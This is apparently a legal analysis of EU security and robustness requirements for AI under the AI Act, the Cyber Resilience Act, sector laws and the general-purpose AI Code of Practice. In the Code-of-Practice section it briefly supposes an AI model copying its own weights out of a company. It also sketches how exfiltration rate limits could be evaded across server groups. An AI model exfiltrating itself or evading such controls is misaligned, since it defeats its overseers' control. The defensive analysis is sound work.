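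The most important legal point in these reports comes from the JRC's (2023) analysis of the cybersecurity requirement in the Commission's proposal for the Act. The JRC found that methods for securing AI models have limits, but that a system can still comply if measures outside the model reduce the risk enough. For example, a tool that ranks job applicants but can be fooled by a well-worded CV might comply if a recruiter checks the stated qualifications before anyone gets an interview. The JRC added that such measures will not always be enough, and that some high-risk systems using emerging AI technologies may be unable to comply at all. A provider could not lawfully put such a system on the market.

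A year later, JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* set out what the Commission's scientists expected from the drafters, based on the final Act and the standardisation request. According to the paper, documents that contain only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity, but too many abstract requirements would be counterproductive. On robustness, the scientists expected criteria for choosing measures and a description of the conditions under which providers must test, but not a complete catalogue of techniques. On cybersecurity, they wanted a risk assessment, security objectives mainly for the whole system, and tests to verify those objectives.

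### What reached the draft standards

| Recommendation | Source | Result in the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the assets to protect | ENISA, 2020 | Yes: prEN 18282 has a clause and a compulsory annex |
| Use common terms for AI security | Digital Watch on ENISA's 2023 review | Partly: some definitions differ from the Act's |
| Define metrics for robustness | Bezombes and colleagues | Not yet: no public draft on robustness |
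| Set competence criteria for assessors | Bezombes and colleagues | Open: a standard on conformity assessment is in development |
| Add sector-specific measures | ENISA, 2023 | No: prEN 18282 is a general standard |
| Require a security risk assessment | JRC | Yes: the first four steps of prEN 18282 |
| Verify security through tests | JRC | Yes, though probably without fixed pass marks |
| Focus on risks to people | JRC | Partly: prEN 18282 also mentions harm to organisations |
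| Link the security and robustness standards | JRC | No: prEN 18282 makes no other standard compulsory |

A match in the table does not prove that a report influenced the drafters, who also had the Act and the Commission's request to work from. The table omits traceability because the free previews of prEN 18282 do not show whether the standard covers it. EN 304 223 partly covers it through records of public training data and hashes. The lack of a link between security and robustness is the most worrying result, since ENISA's experts warned of it in 2023 and the JRC repeated the point in 2024.

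### ENISA on frontier AI

The JRC does not appear to have published a newer report on these requirements. ENISA's view on cybersecurity in the "frontier AI era", published in July (ENISA, 2026), mostly concerns attacks that use AI. It affects Article 15 indirectly, because measures must be appropriate to the risks and ENISA believes the risks to all software have grown.

Its central claim is that advanced models have shortened the time between discovering a vulnerability and exploiting it, potentially to hours or minutes. Models can also combine several minor flaws into a working attack, so a provider can no longer safely ignore flaws it has rated low-risk. ENISA expects that openly available models may reach similar capabilities within 9 to 12 months.

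ENISA's evidence is mixed. The agency wrote a first draft in early May, then consulted national incident response teams, crisis authorities, companies and academics. It ran no experiments. Several of its figures come from security companies or press reports, including the claim that attackers can exploit a new vulnerability within 15 minutes of disclosure. The most striking figures come from one unnamed organisation, which went from about 80 officially registered vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 to nearly 500 a year later, and then to about 500 a day with frontier AI tools. The increase is believable, but the exact rate is not reliable enough to plan around.

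For providers, the hardest problem is how fast to patch. ENISA suggests that human approval may be too slow and that critical services may have to install patches automatically, although a bad patch can break a system. The choice depends on four quantities. Patching without a test is better if

*p*(break) × cost of a failure < *p*(attack during testing) × cost of an attack

Suppose testing a patch for the ranking tool takes three days, and an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing a €50,000 failure, an expected loss of €1,000. If there is a 5% chance of an attack in those three days and the attack would cost €400,000, waiting has an expected loss of €20,000, so the company should patch at once. For software that calculates radiation doses, a bad patch could injure patients before anyone notices, so the hospital might do better to test first and disconnect the software from the network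 in the meantime. ENISA recognises that the options are limited for critical systems and recommends protective measures until a patch is ready.

The trade-off is harder to manage under Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires both protection from attackers and resilience to faults. A provider that patches in an hour to meet the cybersecurity requirement may introduce a fault. ENISA also notes that checking AI-generated patches could itself become a bottleneck.

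EN 304 223 requires logs to be kept but only recommends analysing them, and ENISA's remarks on logging show why this is a weakness. ENISA cites research by the security company Palo Alto Networks which found that in 75% of breaches, existing logs should have revealed the unusual behaviour, but the signs were scattered across different tools and no one acted on them. Analysing the logs would have helped in those cases, while a requirement to keep them would have changed little.

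ENISA's note makes two recommendations on evaluating AI itself. The first is an EU-wide set of benchmarks for evaluating the security of advanced models, with simulated networks and chained attacks. These would mainly measure what a model can do to other systems, so the ranking tool's provider could not use them to find out how easily someone could poison the tool's data. The second is that national authorities build the capacity to evaluate products with AI functions and validate their security. This would matter more for Article 15, because an authority could then check providers' self-assessments with its own tests.

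ENISA also wants developers to make models "structurally constrained (stronger than a guardrail)", but does not explain what such a constraint would be, so a provider could not test for it.

### The 2026 Action Plan

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, is a policy communication, so it creates no duties for providers and does not replace the missing guidelines on Article 15. It does hint at how the Commission reads the Act. It lists prompt injection, data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial attacks among the risks that organisations must assess and mitigate in line with the Act's relevant provisions. Article 15 does not name prompt injection, but a provider that leaves it out of its risk assessment would now be taking a greater legal risk.

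A footnote in the plan describes AI systems used in critical infrastructure as high-risk, but Annex III of the Act covers only those used as safety components, so providers should follow the Act on this point.

The plan makes three promises on testing and guidance:

- **A testing platform, due in the last quarter of 2026.** ENISA and the JRC are to run a secure environment where authorities and operators of critical infrastructure can try out AI for tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. Participants bring their own tools and model access and pay their own costs.
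- **An evaluation capacity for AI models, due in 2027.** It will assess the risks of general-purpose models and the safeguards of their developers. It will not be a conformity assessment body.
- **Guidance from ENISA, starting in the third quarter of 2026.** It will cover protection against AI-powered attacks and the secure use of AI in cybersecurity work, with attention to smaller companies.

None of these is designed to show whether a high-risk system meets Article 15. The Commission states that the platform will not evaluate general-purpose models for compliance with the AI Act either, because testing how well a model performs a security task takes different skills from assessing the risks it poses. An electricity company could use the platform to test whether an AI tool detects intruders in a simulated control network, but the platform would be of little use to the maker of a recruitment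 tool.

The plan also mentions about €200 million in EU research funding for AI-based security tools and for the security of AI itself. Three projects starting at the end of 2026 will work on detecting and recovering from attacks, including adversarial attacks on AI. Their results will come too late for the first providers who must comply in December 2027.

It is uncertain whether the platform will arrive on time. The European Commission's web summary, *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, last updated on 24 November 2026, still described the platform as a future project.

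## Other product laws that set security and safety requirements

Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can count as compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. This does not apply to medical devices, cars or certified aircraft parts, because they have their own security rules. Following the guidance from ETSI, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre gives a provider no legal presumption of compliance.

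### Which products the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), applies to commercial hardware and software whose expected use involves a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. The main duties fall on the manufacturer, which for an AI product is normally also the provider under the AI Act.

Suppose a company sells schools an app that marks exam essays. The AI Act treats the app as high-risk because it evaluates what pupils have learned. The app runs on the school's computers and sends each essay to a scoring model on the company's server. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the server as well as the app, because the app needs the server to mark essays and the company is responsible for the server's software.

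If the company offered the same marking only through a website, there would be no product for the server to support, and the service would probably fall outside the Act. Many recruitment tools work this way, so their providers have to prove compliance with Article 15 by other means. The NIS2 Directive requires larger cloud companies, and operators in sectors such as energy and health, to manage their cybersecurity risks, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) does the same for banks and other financial firms. Neither law makes a product compliant with Article 15, but operators may demand more secure products from suppliers to meet their own duties.

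The scope is complicated enough that the Commission adopted non-binding guidance on 27 July 2026 (Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The guidance contains 67 examples, use cases and flowcharts, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September* (2026).

### What the Act requires

Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act contains the essential requirements, and Part I of the annex covers those for the product itself. It sets a general duty to ensure "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks" and lists 13 specific requirements that apply where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows they are relevant. A product must go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. It must also control access, protect the confidentiality and integrity of data, keep its essential functions available after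 an incident, and record security-related activity.

Part II covers how the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities. The manufacturer must keep a machine-readable list of the product's software components, test the product's security regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and publish information about those it has fixed. Security updates are normally free. The manufacturer must provide this support for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time.

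One of these duties is hard to apply to AI products. Where technically feasible, manufacturers must deliver security updates separately from updates that change how a product works. If pupils discover a phrase that raises their marks, the manufacturer of an essay-scoring system may have to retrain its model, and the new model will also mark some essays without the phrase differently. The manufacturer can argue that separating the two kinds of update is not feasible, but it must still measure the retrained model's accuracy, because the figures it declared under the AI Act may no longer be correct.

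### When the duties start

Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 15 of the AI Act starts to apply to Annex III systems. A provider that launches a product between the two dates probably cannot rely on the Cyber Resilience Act, because the provider cannot yet issue a declaration under it.

The two laws also treat older designs differently. Under the AI Act, new units of a type already on sale can stay exempt if the design does not change significantly. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to each unit that a manufacturer places on the market after its start date. New units of a face-recognition camera first sold in 2026 could therefore be exempt from Article 15 of the AI Act in 2029 but would still have to meet the Cyber Resilience Act.

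The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products that were already on the market. As TechInformed explains, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability, or that a severe incident has affected a product's security. The AI Act requires a report only after serious harm, so an attack may have to be reported only under the Cyber Resilience Act.

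### How one law counts towards the other

Lawyers call the link between the two laws deemed compliance. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act created it. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), repeats it in a new Article 42(3) of the AI Act to make it more visible. For the essay app, it works like this:

1. The company establishes that the app is both a product under the Cyber Resilience Act and a high-risk AI system.
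2. It shows that the app meets the product requirements in Part I of Annex I.
3. It shows that its own processes meet the vulnerability-handling requirements in Part II.
4. Its EU declaration of conformity, the formal statement that the product meets the law, demonstrates that the app reaches the level of cybersecurity required by Article 15.

Authorities must then treat the app as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

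The last step makes the mechanism partly circular, since a company has to demonstrate the level of security in Article 15 to be treated as having reached it. The main benefit is less paperwork, because the company can carry out one risk assessment, keep one set of technical documentation and sign one declaration for both laws. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, sees such links as an attempt to spare companies double burdens, and reads the Cyber Resilience Act as giving content to the AI Act's open term "cybersecurity". That reading works for ordinary product security, but it doesn't help much with AI-specific threats, for which the Cyber Resilience Act refers back to Article 15.

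It is also unclear how a declaration can "demonstrate" a level of security. Annex V of the Cyber Resilience Act requires the declaration to include details such as the product's name, the laws it meets and the standards the manufacturer applied, but not test results. Presumably the declaration must state that the product reaches the level of security required by Article 15 of the AI Act, and the technical documentation must prove it.

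The recitals differ from the articles on partial coverage. According to recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act and recital 19 of the Omnibus, a system complies with Article 15 "in so far as" the declaration covers its requirements. A declaration that covered poisoning but not confidentiality attacks would count for poisoning alone. Article 12 has no such wording and makes the Article 15 level a condition, so a provider that misses part of it may get no benefit. A careful provider would avoid the question by covering all the threats in its declaration.

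Deemed compliance does not cover the duties on accuracy and robustness. Suppose a school's scanner drops the last page of some handwritten essays and the app marks them as unfinished. No attack caused this error, so the company has to show under Article 15(4) that the app can cope with such errors, for instance by checking page numbers. The Cyber Resilience Act requires essential functions to remain available after an incident, and a company can reuse evidence from tests of its backup servers, but this evidence does not create a presumption that the app meets the robustness requirement.

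The Commission has apparently not yet explained how the two laws fit together. Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reported in April that the draft guidance left the subject to possible later documents. Minutes published by the Commission show that its expert group has had on its agenda how the Cyber Resilience Act interacts with the AI Act and DORA.

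### Do the general requirements cover attacks on models?

Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act does not mention models or training data. A pupil might find that an essay-marking app raises the mark by a full grade when an essay ends with a certain meaningless paragraph. Such an essay is an adversarial example, but the pupil submits it in the usual way, without stealing a password or altering a file, and the app marks it wrongly.

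There are good reasons to doubt that the Act covers this. The integrity requirement protects data from changes the user has not authorised, and nobody has changed any data here. Part II assumes that a manufacturer can fix a vulnerability with a patch, but retraining a model against one misleading paragraph usually leaves other paragraphs that still mislead it. Read literally, the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities might even keep nearly every neural network off the market, because researchers can find adversarial examples for almost all of them.

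That last objection is weaker than it looks. The Act defines a vulnerability as any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, which easily includes a model's tendency to reward nonsense. But a vulnerability is only "exploitable" if an attacker could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". If a pupil needs 2,000 attempts to find the right paragraph and the app accepts one essay per exam, the weakness is arguably not exploitable. It becomes exploitable if the company also sells a practice version with unlimited marking.

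Recital 51 supports the broader reading. Under it, the risk assessment for a high-risk system should take account of "data poisoning or adversarial attacks" and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. Recital 77 of the AI Act contains nearly the same passage. Neither recital can create a duty by itself. But the general duty in Part I depends on the risks, so a manufacturer that has identified poisoning as a serious risk can hardly ignore it.

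Poisoning is still the harder case, because it can happen before there is a product. Someone might slip several hundred essays with inflated marks into the company's training data. The integrity requirement covers data that the product stores, transmits or processes, which may not include the company's training archive. The Act does require secure development and due diligence on components from other suppliers. A pre-trained language model probably counts as a component, but a set of marked essays bought from an exam board may not, because the Act defines components as software or hardware.

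| Threat in Article 15(5) | Closest requirements in the Cyber Resilience Act | How well they fit |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data integrity, secure development | Well for data in the product, less well for earlier training data |
| Model poisoning | Due diligence on components, program integrity | Well for tampering, less well for hidden triggers |
| Adversarial examples | No known exploitable vulnerabilities | Depends on how practical the attack is |
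| Confidentiality attacks | Confidentiality, access control | Well for theft, less well for copying through permitted queries |
| Model flaws | No known exploitable vulnerabilities, regular testing | Only if an attacker can exploit the flaw |

The broader reading is more convincing, mainly because of the general duty. The choice of reading makes little difference to deemed compliance, since the declaration has to demonstrate the Article 15 level either way, but it matters more for reporting. If the misleading paragraph is a vulnerability and the company has reliable evidence that pupils are maliciously exploiting it, the company already has to send its warning within 24 hours.

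A provider could cover all the requirements by combining general product-security standards, for the Cyber Resilience Act, with prEN 18282, a draft CEN-CENELEC standard, for the AI-specific threats.

### Who checks the product

A high-risk AI system subject to both laws normally goes through the AI Act's conformity assessment, which also covers the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act. The company behind the essay app can therefore assess its own compliance with both laws.

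The Cyber Resilience Act makes an exception for products whose failure could compromise many others. It divides "important" products into two classes. Class I includes password managers, operating systems and network management systems, and class II includes firewalls. A short list of "critical" products includes smartcards and smart meter gateways. Most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves, so without the exception a provider could avoid an outside check on such a product by adding high-risk AI to it.

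| High-risk AI product that the provider assesses itself under the AI Act | Who assesses its cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary product | The provider |
| Important, class I, with harmonised standards applied in full | The provider |
| Important, class I, without such standards | An outside body |
| Important, class II | An outside body, or a European cybersecurity certificate |
| Critical | A European certificate if the Commission requires one, otherwise as for class II |

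For example, a telecoms supplier might sell a network management system that uses AI to reroute emergency calls when a line fails. If the system is a safety component and therefore high-risk, the supplier can assess its accuracy, robustness and human oversight itself. But network management systems belong to class I, so an outside body must assess the cybersecurity unless the supplier fully applies harmonised standards or an equivalent that the Act accepts. Only a product's core function determines whether it is an important product, so the essay app does not become one because it contains a password manager.

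Products under the sector laws in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, such as toys, follow the conformity assessment procedure in their own law. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. Under the Digital Omnibus, a manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI keeps that option only if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. No standard on robustness has been cited in the Official Journal yet, so a maker of toys with high-risk AI could not use the option today. Under the same provision, high-risk AI does not by itself force a manufacturer to choose an outside assessment, but in practice this depends on JTC 21 finishing its standards.

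### The first supporting standard

Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are at a similar stage to those for the AI Act. The first appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. It sets out general principles for managing cybersecurity from a product's design to the end of its life. More than 30 standards are in preparation.

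This description matches EN 40000-1-2. DIN's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025) notes that the draft contained no activities specific to a type of product, and EVS's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* says it covers general principles and risk management. The standard can help the essay company organise its risk assessment, but it is too general to show that the app resists any particular attack. The Commission has apparently not cited it in the Official Journal, so it gives no presumption of conformity yet.

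prEN 40000-1-4, on generic security requirements for products, would be more useful to most AI providers. It supports Part I of Annex I, but the committee is still drafting it, according to Applus+ Laboratories' *CRA requirements standards mapping*. The essay app isn't in a special product category, so this may be the only standard with detailed product requirements for it.

Important products are better served by draft standards. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ETSI published 17 final drafts on 13 August, each for one product category. One covers network management systems, so the telecoms supplier may be able to assess its own product once the Commission cites the finished standard. Several drafts require modern cryptography, secure default settings, a list of software components and updates after sale. These measures are sensible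 for any product, but they would not stop someone from feeding the AI misleading data about which lines are working. ETSI expected final versions by December 2026, which looks optimistic because comments on some drafts were open until mid-November.

### Three sectors with their own rules

Industrial machines, medical devices and aircraft had safety rules long before the AI Act, and lawmakers have connected each sector to the Act differently.

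| | Machinery | Medical devices | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in Annex I of the AI Act | Section B | Section A | Section B |
| Does Article 15 apply directly? | No | Yes, from August 2028 | No |
| Does the Cyber Resilience Act apply? | Yes, to connected machines | No | Not to certified products |
| How the AI Act's requirements reach the sector | The Commission must add them to machinery law | Directly | Future aviation rules must take them into account |
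| Deadline for that step | 2 August 2028 | None needed | None |

### Machinery

The Digital Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so Article 15 no longer applies directly to a machine that is high-risk because of its AI safety component. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given to it by lawmakers. These acts must reflect the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, and the duties on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. They must ensure a level of protection "consistent" with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028.

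Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to gain a presumption of conformity with the new requirements. If the delegated acts are late, Article 15 will not apply in the meantime, and only the existing machinery rules will protect workers from faults in AI.

The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from January 2027. Section 1.2.1 of its Annex III requires that a fault in the hardware or logic of a control system not lead to a hazardous situation, whereas Article 15 of the AI Act requires only that a system be "as resilient as possible". For example, if a warehouse robot uses a camera to stop its arm when a person is nearby, and the camera cable breaks, the robot must not continue as though nobody were there. The safe response is simple for this robot because it can stop.

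The same section requires the manufacturer to set limits for the safety functions in its risk assessment, and prohibits the machine from changing its own settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. For example, if the robot must stop a metre away from a person to be safe, the manufacturer has to make it impossible for the robot to learn to stop at 40 centimetres so that it can move more boxes. Article 15's rule on feedback loops does not require fixed limits of this kind.

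Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against both accidental and intentional corruption, so they do not have to decide whether there was an attacker. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to that software. It is less certain whether "data" includes the images used to train the camera system. Poisoned training images could make the robot overlook people in yellow jackets without anyone touching the finished machine.

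Connected machines must meet the Cyber Resilience Act as well as the Machinery Regulation. Complying with one does not replace complying with the other, according to the Commission's published answers, as reported by the consultancy IBF Solutions. Recital 53 of the Cyber Resilience Act suggests that work done for that Act can help with sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation, but the manufacturer has to demonstrate the overlap. For example, signed software updates are useful under both laws, but the maker of a robot arm still has to show separately that a failed update leaves the arm in a safe state.

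### Medical devices

If the Medical Devices Regulation requires an outside body to assess AI software that looks for tumours in X-rays, the software must meet both that regulation and Article 15 of the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, so the software's manufacturer cannot rely on that Act to be deemed compliant with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

The Medical Devices Regulation already contains rules on faults and security. Devices that include software must be reliable, and the manufacturer must reduce the risks from a single fault as far as possible. The devices must also give repeatable results, which Article 15 of the AI Act does not require. The security rules require software development to take account of information security and require protection against unauthorised access, but they do not name poisoning or adversarial examples. Article 15 therefore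 adds most to these rules where someone attacks the model itself, for example by altering a few pixels in a scan.

In June 2025, the Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, which both bring together national authorities, published joint guidance on medical device law and the AI Act. The question-and-answer document treats the laws as complementary. A manufacturer can add AI-specific risks to its existing risk management and keep one set of technical documentation. The guidance is not binding, and its dates for high-risk devices are outdated because it predates the Digital Omnibus.

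The Digital Omnibus simplifies the outside assessment. Bodies that already assess medical devices can also check the AI Act's requirements if their existing authorisation included a review of the relevant competence and independence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before Article 15 starts to apply to these devices. The Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on fitting the AI Act's risk and quality management into existing procedures.

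In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of medical-device law that would also move these devices to Section B. The reform would require manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, much as the Cyber Resilience Act does for other products. The Omnibus left medical devices in Section A, and by early December 2026 the separate reform had apparently not become law. If lawmakers adopt the move, Article 15 will stop applying directly to the X-ray software, and the software's protection against attacks on its model will depend on what the Commission adds to medical-device law. Manufacturers preparing for 2028 therefore face two possible sets of rules, although testing a model against manipulated scans would be useful under either.

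### Aviation

When the Commission makes aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, "into account". The Digital Omnibus extended this duty to seven more articles of the main aviation regulation, because the original AI Act had left out some of the powers under which the Commission makes such rules. The wording is weaker than for machinery, since it sets no deadline and does not require the same level of protection.

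The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, covers machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. EASA plans a further proposal to adapt the general framework to individual fields of aviation. By early December 2026 EASA had apparently not issued final rules.

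The proposal builds on learning assurance, an idea from EASA's earlier concept papers, under which an applicant has to justify each step from the choice of data to the finished model. For a camera system that helps pilots find the runway, for example, the manufacturer first defines the conditions in which it should work, such as daylight and visibility of at least three kilometres. It then shows that the training images represent those conditions, tests whether small changes in an image change the result, and makes the system recognise when it is outside its limits, as it might be with snow on the runway. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA also expects applicants to identify security threats specific to AI that could affect safety.

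Aviation depends on this kind of evidence because testing alone cannot prove the required reliability. For large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure condition must normally have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this by testing with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers therefore combine components so that no single failure causes a catastrophe. If the runway camera is wrong, the pilot and an independent navigation system can still prevent a crash.

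The aviation rules are much more specific than Article 15 of the AI Act, but they protect only against harm from flying. They would not help someone whom an airline's recruitment software wrongly rejected, and that software falls under Annex III of the Act anyway.

### When sector law can replace parts of the AI Act

The Digital Omnibus also gave the Commission the power, in Article 2(13) of the AI Act, to limit duties that a sector law already covers. This power applies to Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include requirements for robustness and cybersecurity as well as documentation. The Commission may use it only if the sector law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the AI Act requirement in question, and if the limitation does not reduce the overall level of protection.

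The power covers only products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. Machinery and aviation are in Section B, and most of the AI Act does not apply to products in that section. The power also does not cover Annex III systems, such as recruitment software, unless they are also Section A products.

By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify the systems, the duties and the conditions. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. An act adopted on the last day could take effect as late as February 2028. That would leave manufacturers only about six months before the requirements apply, so many will have to prepare for the full set of duties.

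It is hard to judge whether two laws protect people equally well when neither sets numerical requirements. For the X-ray software, the Commission could reasonably find that the medical rules on risk management match much of Article 9. The medical rules on single faults might also replace part of Article 15(4), on resilience to faults and errors. Limiting Article 15(5) would be harder to justify, because the medical rules do not mention poisoned training data or manipulated inputs.

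Fundamental rights are another difficulty. Suppose the X-ray software works well on average but misses more tumours in women because its training data came mostly from men. A sector law focused mainly on overall clinical benefit might allow the software even if the AI Act's rules on data and bias would not. The Commission would have to keep the Act's data and bias rules in place for such a device, even if it found the medical rules on faults fully equivalent to the Act's.

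## Security duties for general-purpose AI models

Many AI products run on another company's general-purpose AI model, the AI Act's term for a model with no single intended purpose. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Suppose a company sells ambulance services a program that ranks emergency calls by urgency, using a language model rented from an AI developer. The program is a high-risk AI system under Annex III, so Article 15 applies to it, while the model is subject to separate rules.

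The Act's security duties for general-purpose AI models cover only those with systemic risk, meaning models so capable that they could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The duties are in Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, more than two years before Article 15 will apply to any high-risk system. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

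### Article 55 compared with Article 15

Article 55(1), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires the model's provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents without undue delay and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

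| Subject | Article 15, high-risk systems | Article 55, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Level of security | "Appropriate" | "Adequate" |
| What the provider protects | The system's use, outputs and performance | The model and its physical infrastructure |
| Accuracy | Provider declares levels and metrics | Not mentioned |
| Errors and faults | "As resilient as possible" | Not mentioned |
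| Feedback loops | Provider eliminates or reduces the risk | Not mentioned |
| Data and model poisoning | Measures where appropriate | Not named |
| Adversarial inputs | Measures where appropriate | Adversarial testing for systemic risks |
| Confidentiality attacks | Measures where appropriate | Not named, but recital 115 covers theft and leaks |

Articles 15 and 55 use "adversarial" for different problems. An adversarial example under Article 15 causes the system to make a mistake, such as when emergency-call software ranks a heart attack last. Testers under Article 55 mostly try to make the model do something dangerous, such as explain how to make a virus more infectious. A model that refuses every such request could still rank emergency calls badly.

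Recital 115, on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* page, lists the cybersecurity threats the lawmakers had in mind: accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft, cyberattacks and the circumvention of safety measures. It suggests securing the model's weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers and remove its safeguards through further training, and the provider cannot get the copy back.

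Article 55 does not mention robustness, so it does not require AI developers to keep their models reliable for ordinary users. It covers a fault only if the fault could contribute to a systemic risk.

### The attackers a provider must withstand

Article 55 gives even less detail than Article 15. Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. Georgetown University's CSET called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

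Under the Code, a provider must define a "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers that its defences are meant to stop. The goal must always include outside attackers who don't work for a state. The Code describes them as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, and who have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company.

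The goal must also cover insiders, including disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models. A model with access to the company's computers might copy its own weights elsewhere. Article 15 has no equivalent requirement, since it concerns attacks by unauthorised third parties.

The explicit minimum does not include foreign intelligence services. But the provider must add "other expected threat actors" and take account of its models' current and expected capabilities, so a leading developer would find it hard to justify leaving intelligence services out, though a smaller one might be able to. The minimum defines attackers by team size and budget. If ENISA is right about how much AI speeds up attacks, ten people with €1 million can now do considerably more than when the Code appeared in July 2025, which makes the minimum harder to meet.

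The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. This makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little. But it also removes the commitment to protect the model against sabotage, and a poisoned model can do a lot of damage in an ambulance service even if it isn't worth stealing. Article 55 has no such exemption, so a careful provider would keep its defences against tampering.

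### The listed measures

An appendix lists security objectives and a measure for each. A provider may replace a measure if the alternative achieves the same objective. Examples include:

- **General security:** multi-factor authentication, email filtering and regular software updates.
- **Protection of the weights:** a register of every device that stores them, encryption, and restricted access to data centres.
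- **Interfaces:** approval for each person and program with access to the weights, with a check at least every six months.
- **Insiders:** background checks, sandboxes (isolated environments) around models, and checks of training data for signs of tampering.
- **Assurance:** frequent attack exercises, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and a team that responds to alarms.

The Code also suggests limiting the rate at which data can leave an interface. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the servers holding them can send out only 100 kilobytes per second, enough for about 25,000 short pieces of text a second. Copying the weights would take 116 days, which gives the security team time to notice. A service with 100 times as many users needs a limit 100 times higher, which cuts the copying time to 28 hours. A large provider therefore needs separate limits for small groups of servers,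 and must still watch for an attacker who uses several groups at once.

Independent review is the weakest part of the list. The Code calls for outside security reviews "if internal expertise is inadequate", which the provider judges for itself. The Code is stricter about evaluations of what a model can do. The provider must bring in qualified outside evaluators for these unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the provider searched early and found nobody suitable. The provider must also include any available report from an outside security review in the documentation it sends the AI Office.

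The Code does set a robustness requirement for a provider's safety measures, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. These measures must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the provider has to test them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The provider must also make its evaluations reproducible. The maker of the emergency software cannot learn from any of this how often the model misunderstands a caller with a strong accent.

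### Incident deadlines

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Three of these deadlines match those for high-risk systems in Article 73. The additional five-day deadline requires a provider to report stolen weights even if nobody has been hurt yet. After the initial report, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

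The deadlines run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved. If the emergency software ranks a call wrongly and the patient dies, the ambulance service and the software company will probably know long before the provider does. The Code therefore requires the provider to tell its customers about any direct channels for reporting incidents.

### Legal effect and signatories

Like other codes of practice, the Code gives no presumption of conformity, and according to its introduction, adhering to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Article 55(2), as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets providers rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is published. Providers may also comply in other ways, but they have to justify these to the Commission.

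European Parliament Research found that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standard for general-purpose models. Instead, the Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to a standard.

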